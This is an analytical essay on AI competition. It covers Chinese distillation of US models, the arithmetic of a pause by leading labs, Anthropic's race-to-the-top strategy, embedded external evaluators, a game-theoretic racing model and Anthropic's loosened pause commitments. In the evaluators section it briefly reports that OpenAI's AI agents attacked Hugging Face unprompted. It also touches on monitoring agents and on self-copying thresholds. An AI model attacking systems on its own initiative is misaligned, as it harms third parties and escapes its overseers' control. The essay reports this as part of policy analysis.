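Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished answers, but those can be enough to train a student.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how researchers use distillation. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could become dependent on others' breakthroughs.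 A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Distillation can use small amounts of data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with roughly 4 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), whereas it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens from the exchanges attributed to it, about 25 times what DeepSeek had used to distill R1.

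### The advisory and the Chinese response

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun of "industrial-scale" distillation. The agencies wrote that such campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reports. The campaigns had been going on since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

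The agencies also alleged that Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and that Alibaba used several Claude models and GPT-5, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so if the allegation is right, Moonshot was training Kimi K3 on the model's answers within weeks.

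American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official who described the talks to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to distill American models.

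China has made the same accusation in return. Its commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* likewise says that Western developers use Chinese models as teachers. American companies near the frontier have less to gain from distilling Chinese models, which are usually weaker than their own.

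### How much of the catch-up comes from copying

The US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, because the US government wants to justify restrictions and the developers want credit for their own research.

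In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. If distillation cuts the compute needed threefold, it offsets a little under half of a tenfold disadvantage, measured in doublings. If the reduction is fivefold, it offsets 70%. On this rough estimate, distillation could be the largest single factor and still leave the developers to close a good deal of the gap themselves.

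A developer that distills a rival's model still has to do reinforcement learning. Distillation can give the model a better start, but the developer has to build the practice tasks and pay for the compute to run them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may also be a sign of copying. The government testers switched off the American models' safeguards, but paying customers get versions that refuse many hacking requests, so someone collecting those versions' answers would find fewer examples of successful attacks. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into this skill. Other open-weight models have been catching up at hacking anyway. The British AI Security Institute reports that the lag in its tests fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven.

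White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Detection can stop a company from collecting new answers from American models, but the company's own model keeps what it has already learned, and any weights the company has published can't be taken back.

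### What followers would do if the leaders stopped

A simple calculation shows why dependence matters. Suppose all the frontier developers stop improving their models for *T* months, and the best follower is *ℓ* months behind. For the first *ℓ* months it can keep its usual pace, because there are still better models to learn from. After that it has to find its own way, and its pace drops by a share *d*, which measures its dependence on the leaders. If *T* is longer than *ℓ*, the pause delays the frontier by

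*ℓ* + *d*(*T* − *ℓ*) months

For a twelve-month pause and a follower seven months behind, this gives:

| Follower's dependence (*d*) | Follower's position when the pause ends | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 5 months ahead of the leaders | 7 months |
| Half (0.5) | 2.5 months ahead | 9.5 months |
| Complete (1) | Level with the leaders | 12 months |

Even a completely independent follower needs seven months to reach the point where the leaders stopped. A pause shorter than seven months would therefore delay the frontier by the full length of the pause, while shrinking the leaders' head start.

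A single company can't expect this much, because its closest competitors are other American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average in the current generation, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If the nearest rival is two months behind and doesn't depend on the leader, a twelve-month pause by the leader delays the frontier by only two months. Chinese companies could also distill GPT or Gemini instead if Anthropic withdrew Claude. Moonshot allegedly made a similar switch between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

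One company's restraint matters more when it has a method no other company has, as OpenAI did for a few months after o1. Even that lead may have been shorter than it looked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method internally about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

The offset rate *r* misses part of this effect because it counts only compute. A follower might take over every chip a leader gives up and still make slower progress with them because it has less to learn from. If the follower was buying chips partly because the leader had shown what they could do, it would also buy fewer, so *r* would be lower than "others would do it anyway" suggests.

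However, Chinese companies' current behavior may make *d* look larger than it is. They copy partly because copying is cheaper than original research as long as others have better models. If the leaders stopped advancing, Chinese companies could move people and chips to their own ideas, and DeepSeek's work on V3 and R1 suggests some of those ideas would be good.

Followers have also become less dependent on any one company. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese developers hurried to build their own language models after ChatGPT. Others started only after DeepSeek's success, and many Chinese companies needed just six months to approach the best open models, according to a November 2025 comment by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025). These newcomers could learn from DeepSeek's published weights and methods even if OpenAI released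 nothing more.

A leading company that wants to slow its followers can continue its own research and make distillation harder by keeping its strongest models to itself or selling them only to selected customers. But this reduces revenue and conflicts with OpenAI's 2023 plan to let society adjust through a series of public releases, each of which also gives competitors a better model to distill.

Distillation adds to the overhang much as the spread of better algorithms does, because it lets a company with spare hardware bring its models close to the leader's level without repeating all of the leader's work. It helps much less with surpassing the leader.

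### Chip controls

Followers need chips to use what they copy, because smaller models learn less from the same teacher model. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The models DeepSeek distilled from it, with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), scored 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%. Companies also need compute for experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on these than on their final training runs.

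The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not completely. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* attributes DeepSeek's large stock of chips to the slowness of the controls. The US government announced further restrictions on November 16, 2026. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. After that it is less certain, because China may produce more of its own chips, and its companies can already smuggle foreign ones or rent them abroad.

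The controls also affect who gets the compute an American developer gives up. Chinese companies can't legally buy many of the chips, so they contribute little to *r* unless they rent the capacity through a cloud company. Other American developers are much more likely to take the compute.

Distillation partly gets around the export controls, because a Chinese company can benefit from a model that someone else trained on chips it couldn't buy. American companies that complain about this, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, are assuming that access to their models changes how fast Chinese companies advance. They can still worry that an authoritarian government might get powerful AI first, but they can't also argue that their own restraint would be useless because Chinese companies would advance just as fast anyway.

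## Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

Anthropic defends its own scaling by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful developer among the leaders can change how all of them build it. Unlike the overhang argument, this defense holds only if other companies behave better because Anthropic exists, and if that improvement outweighs whatever Anthropic adds to the race.

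### Why a safety company wanted frontier models

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several of them had led the training of GPT-3. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives safety researchers' need for frontier models as a major reason for the company to exist. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. The paper also argues that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

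The company admitted that this created a difficult trade-off. Safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. Anthropic therefore generally didn't publish its work on capabilities. It had also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In an early podcast interview, chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic should build only what its safety work required, and shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other companies.

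Anthropic probably gave up a good deal by holding Claude back, since it might have had the first popular chatbot. The decision delayed the AI boom by months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

*Core views* also said that if alignment proved close to impossible, Anthropic would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that governments and other institutions could stop dangerous development. A warning from a company with a frontier model and a lot of revenue to lose should be more believable than one from an outsider.

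In his notes on the essay, titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak found it unpersuasive. It didn't discuss incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate. It also didn't explain why other labs would take notice of the safety work Anthropic published. Amodei tries to answer this last question in later essays.

### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that Opus, the largest version, beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks. The company also said that being at the frontier was the best way to steer AI toward good outcomes. Some of its supporters were dismayed because they thought Anthropic had promised to stay slightly behind the frontier.

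One of them was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Talking to Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, the writer who had guessed how Microsoft trained Sydney, discussed the matter with Amodei at length in October 2022 and understood much the same. He described a policy under which Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but release only the second-best and wait for somebody else to move first.

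It isn't clear that Claude 3 advanced the frontier. Anthropic compared it with the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and noted in a footnote that people had reported higher scores for a newer version. That newer version beat Claude 3 Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores. Some people who used Opus for their daily work still preferred it, especially for programming and mathematics.

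The more serious argument was about honesty. An Anthropic researcher said that even before joining, he had never believed the company would refuse to advance the state of the art, only that it would think carefully about each release. By then Anthropic had a written policy that let it scale as fast as it could put the required safeguards in place, with no rule about staying behind other companies. Critics replied that few people had interpreted the policy as a change of course. They pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern saw no necessary contradiction, since a company can be far ahead in private and still hold back its releases. Critics thought Anthropic had benefited from telling safety-minded supporters one thing and investors another.

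Karnofsky argued in 2023 that staying slightly behind the frontier would be a good answer to the charge of accelerating AI development. Anthropic can no longer use that answer, since by Kaplan's account some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier. The good it does through its influence now has to outweigh a real contribution to the speed of development.

### How the race to the top works

Anthropic calls its strategy a race to the top, meaning competition in which companies copy one another's safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, gives the fullest account. Anthropic is supposed to show that a company can adopt a responsible practice and still succeed commercially, and market pressure then makes other companies adopt it too. Amodei says the phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

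Publication is the simplest way for a practice to spread. If Anthropic develops and publishes a safety method, rivals can adopt it for much less than it would have cost them to invent it.

Amodei puts more weight on recruiting. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of one of its responsible practices. When candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. After a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because frontier developers compete for fairly few researchers, and a company may prefer adopting a popular safety practice to losing several of them. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

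Practices can also spread through the law. When a company publishes a detailed analysis of its risks, legislators can see that this is feasible and require it of every company, including those that wouldn't do it to attract recruits.

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He thinks Anthropic's record supports it, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right.

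Rivals seldom explain why they change their practices, so the evidence for the recruiting effect is mostly Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that it could mislead rivals. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise the practice, so a rival may overestimate how much recruits care about it. The effect should also be weaker for expensive practices. A company might publish a safety policy to please recruits, but it is unlikely to give up a profitable model for them.

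### Safety frameworks after 2023

The best-known example of copying is the frontier safety framework. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and counts 11 others that have done so since. Anthropic (2026) claims credit for encouraging them, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also points to laws in California and New York and to the European Union's code of practice, all of which now call for something similar from frontier developers.

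Anthropic very probably influenced the form of these documents. It is much less certain that rivals would have had no frameworks without it. METR was promoting the same idea in 2023 and advised Anthropic on its policy. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks, so many of the later ones fulfilled that promise. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic provided the template and brought the first few frameworks forward by some months.

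A company also may not need to have the best model for others to copy its practices. Anthropic's policy, its most widely copied practice, spread while the company was behind. When Anthropic published it, its best public model was Claude 2, which was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, and it says that some other companies have added similar ones. The similarity is the only evidence that Anthropic influenced them, and any company whose model might help a terrorist has its own reasons to install a filter.

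Some of what Anthropic hoped for didn't happen. It had expected its capability thresholds to create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous, and to give it a strong case for asking other companies and governments to act. But tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, and government action was slow. Companies can also follow a leader in weakening their safety policies. When Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026, GovAI worried that others would use this as an excuse to do the same.

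### Embedded evaluators in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

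Altman responded almost immediately. In a September 12 post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". Two days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected the new emphasis on safety to involve a trade-off, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

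It is rare for a chief executive to name a competitor's idea and promise to match it, and this is the strongest evidence that the race to the top works. But other pressures were pushing OpenAI the same way:

- During the summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) places Altman's promise after both this attack and Anthropic's announcement.
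- Evaluators had been asking for more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR study their most capable internal models. In March, METR (2026) also tested Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, partly to work out how to embed outsiders in a company.
- The White House drew up an agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions signing it.

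According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI credited the Accord when it announced its program in November and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but concluded that the program fell short of what Altman had promised.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A researcher told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such arrangements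 yet, and that OpenAI expects to deepen these arrangements over time.

Anthropic's version has limits too. The company gave a METR team employee-like access in October, but it can redact what the evaluators publish, and it heavily redacted the METR assessment described earlier.

Like Sophie, the doctor in MacAskill's example, Anthropic can claim credit only for what wouldn't have happened without it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would probably have admitted some outside evaluators under the Accord anyway. Anthropic can take credit for whatever its example added, such as an earlier start, broader access, or a public promise that critics can hold Altman to. Anthropic may also have influenced the Accord itself, which would make its contribution larger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) shows that evaluators would have kept pushing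 for access regardless. It argues that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Two races at once

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster by competing to build the most capable AI, and to be more careful by competing on safety. This would be a good trade if the safety practices were good enough, but he considers even Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. In his view, the world gets faster AI development and precautions that won't work. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can lead on safety from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence, and the history of safety frameworks supports this.

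Amodei could answer that what he is asking of companies has changed since 2023, along with Anthropic's rank. Publishing a policy takes little effort, but the steps he now wants companies to take could delay them by months. A rival might follow a leader that accepts such a delay and ignore a company that was already behind. No past example settles this, because no leader has yet induced its rivals to adopt anything nearly as demanding.

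Other critics point to Anthropic's effect on the field. It became another strong competitor, and in 2023 one commenter was already blaming it for bringing advanced AI months closer. It also hired a large share of the people who worry most about AI risk, who might otherwise have improved safety at other companies, worked for governments, or criticized the industry more freely. Some critics also blame the founders for speeding up AI through their earlier work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. They argue that no safety result from Anthropic has been important enough to make up for that acceleration.

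The effect of Anthropic's fundraising is harder to judge. A defender can say that it diverted investment from less careful companies. Google might have spent the same billions on its own models, and venture capitalists might have backed a startup with no interest in safety. This is an offset rate for dollars instead of chips. But there is little sign that Anthropic made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, and a second successful laboratory probably persuaded some investors to put more into AI overall. Fundraising also gives investors influence. Amodei has written that an investor gains "soft power" over a company that hopes to raise more from that investor in later rounds.

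Critics also question Anthropic's influence on law, accusing it of trying to weaken some of the strictest proposals, including California's SB 1047, while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill in 2024, then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Amodei has since fought an attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and in his November essay he calls for a federal law that would require risk assessments, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. If Congress passes such a law partly because of Anthropic, the benefit could exceed that of everything the company has achieved by example.

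### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join

Carlsmith, whose essay on restraining AI appeared earlier, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Before starting, he wrote down his reasons for joining and an unusually harsh description of the company's business.

He thought AI of the kind Anthropic builds had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to build it. In his view, ordinary benefits such as new medicines didn't justify the risk, and the only defensible reason for building it was that somebody else might otherwise.

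He still guessed that Anthropic did more good than harm. A frontier company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as demonstrating dangerous behavior in the strongest models, setting an example for the industry, or calling for a pause with some authority. He thought these outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race, and the world of 2025 seemed worse to him when he imagined it without the company. But he warned that this thought experiment can mislead, because it has to account for what all of Anthropic's employees would be doing instead.

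Carlsmith also separated the question of whether Anthropic should exist from the question of whether he should work there. To a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so working for a harmful one is usually a bad idea. But he knew people whose safety work seemed clearly good even though their employers might be harmful. His own job could therefore be worthwhile even if Anthropic's existence was a mistake. This reasoning makes sense for someone working on Claude's character, but it can't justify the company.

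He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He wrote that Anthropic might someday be obliged to drop out of the race, and that he wished he were more confident it would. He accepted shares in the company, at least for the time being, and acknowledged that they could bias him.

Some people object to this way of reasoning about what others would do. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, thinks critics exaggerate how much his money sped up AI. But he concedes that their complaint is fair under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. If every worried investor and engineer concludes that the race will go on without them, together they may supply much of the money and labor that sustain it. Carlsmith answered that some developers plan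 to continue regardless of what anyone else does. Anthropic wouldn't be choosing for those developers, so he didn't think the theory required the company to shut down alone.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

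The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and otherwise a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters much more than cutting corners.

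Suppose at first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, so that all of them choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then

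1 − μ/(*en*)

as long as μ is smaller than *en*. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67% and a fourth to 75%. Halving enmity, *e*, lowers these figures to zero, 33% and 50%. The risk arises from each team choosing its best response to the others, even if no team is reckless.

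More information can increase the risk of disaster. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader only needs to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second-best team, and it takes large risks when the race is close. For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

An extra team makes the race safer in one situation. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.9%, though the race was already fairly safe with two.

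### Does a careful team escape the model?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams want the same things and respond to competition in the same way. Anthropic's defenders would say that a safety-minded company is meant to differ on both counts. The model is simple enough to modify to include such a company. Suppose two ordinary teams are racing with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, nobody knows anyone's capability, and a third team enters that always chooses complete safety.

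Each ordinary team adjusts to the newcomer by choosing the *s* that gives it the best chance of winning safely. That value satisfies *s* = 1/2 − *s*³/6, so *s* is about 0.48. The same method applies to a careful team with a large advantage in ability, and to an ordinary team whose published methods make safety easier for everyone.

| Race | Safety level of the ordinary teams | Chance of disaster |
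|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 0.50 | 50% |
| A third ordinary team joins | 0.33 | 67% |
| A fully careful team of equal ability joins | 0.48 | 50% |
| A fully careful team joins with capability between 1 and 2, not 0 and 1 | 0.27 | 29% |
| A third ordinary team joins and halves the cost of safety for all | 0.67 | 33% |

A careful team of equal ability does almost no harm or good. Its precautions slow it down, so it wins less than 4% of the time, and its presence makes the others slightly less careful.

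The careful team has to be far ahead to reduce the danger by winning. In the fourth row, it is always more capable than both rivals, and the chance of disaster falls to 29%. But the rivals respond to its strength by cutting their safety level almost in half, and they still win 40% of the races. This resembles Mowshowitz's complaint about inducing others to race, although in this example the leader's care more than offsets the rivals' cuts to safety.

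The last row is closest to the race to the top. This team is as competitive as the others and takes the same risks, but its research lowers the cost of safety for all of them. It has to lower that cost by a third to offset the harm of its own entry, and any further reduction is a net benefit. It is unknown whether Anthropic's published work has lowered its rivals' costs by that much. Some of its methods also make models more useful, as RLHF did, and can therefore speed up the race.

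The careful team's advantage depends on staying careful. A company with investors, competitors and a payroll may struggle to maintain complete safety, and if it starts responding to rivals as they respond to one another, the second row applies. If nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, even a careful winner causes a disaster. Enmity also matters, because a company that regards a rival's success as nearly as bad as a disaster has a strong reason to take risks. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

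In the model, teams cut safety because they expect others to do the same, and an agreement to stop doing so does little if nobody can check it. Embedded evaluators could make such an agreement more credible by verifying precautions without revealing capabilities, but reports that show how close a rival is could make the race more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues' model estimates how risky the first powerful AI will be, but not when it will arrive, so an additional team in the model can't bring the date forward. In reality, Anthropic's talent, money and competition with other companies may do so, which would leave every team, including the careful ones, less time to learn how to make AI safe.

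## Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In the racing model, a careful team helps only if it stays careful when that puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic committed to this in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

### The 2023 commitment

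The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, Anthropic's best public model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect its weights well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and governments could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

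Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for the next level. "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more compute. It planned to test for dangerous abilities at regular intervals during training, and it set the tests to give a warning somewhat before the real danger point. If a model passed the danger point anyway, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

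In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the excuse that rivals' models might be just as dangerous. It argued that another company's creating a catastrophic risk would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to create one, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". Glover's weapons scientist makes the same excuse. Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

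Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, describes the policy as a set of protocols "we are unilaterally adopting" and calls the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The promise now depended on what rivals did, though few people seem to have noticed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the March version, still introduces the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

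### What version 3.0 put in its place

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a major government could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own. Anthropic's own, weaker commitments are to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of its critical development work, examine its models' behavior, and report what it finds. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

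The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it concludes that the industry is creating a high risk, it can still go ahead partly on the grounds that rivals would create much of that risk anyway, a justification it rejected in 2023. It must then use the Risk Report to compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

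An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. In the table, "highly capable" models are those that pass the threshold for speeding up AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
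| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

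None of these requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against even one careless competitor, which is the situation it gives as its reason for changing the policy. The commitment for when Anthropic leads is also limited in time, because it ends once the lead is no longer significant. A company that stops while its nearest rival continues loses about a month of its lead every month, so with a six-month lead, Anthropic would have to hold back for less than six months.

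In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and described this as mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps that sentence and redefines the research threshold. Anthropic's models now meet the threshold if they could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. A model that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere doesn't meet it.

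According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

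The first commitment in the table may therefore be partly in force. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor is close, which is unlikely because the leading companies release new models so often. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models. The appendix probably doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything, so this pause looks voluntary.

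### Why a lone pause might make the world less safe

Anthropic starts from the fact that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

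Kaplan told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

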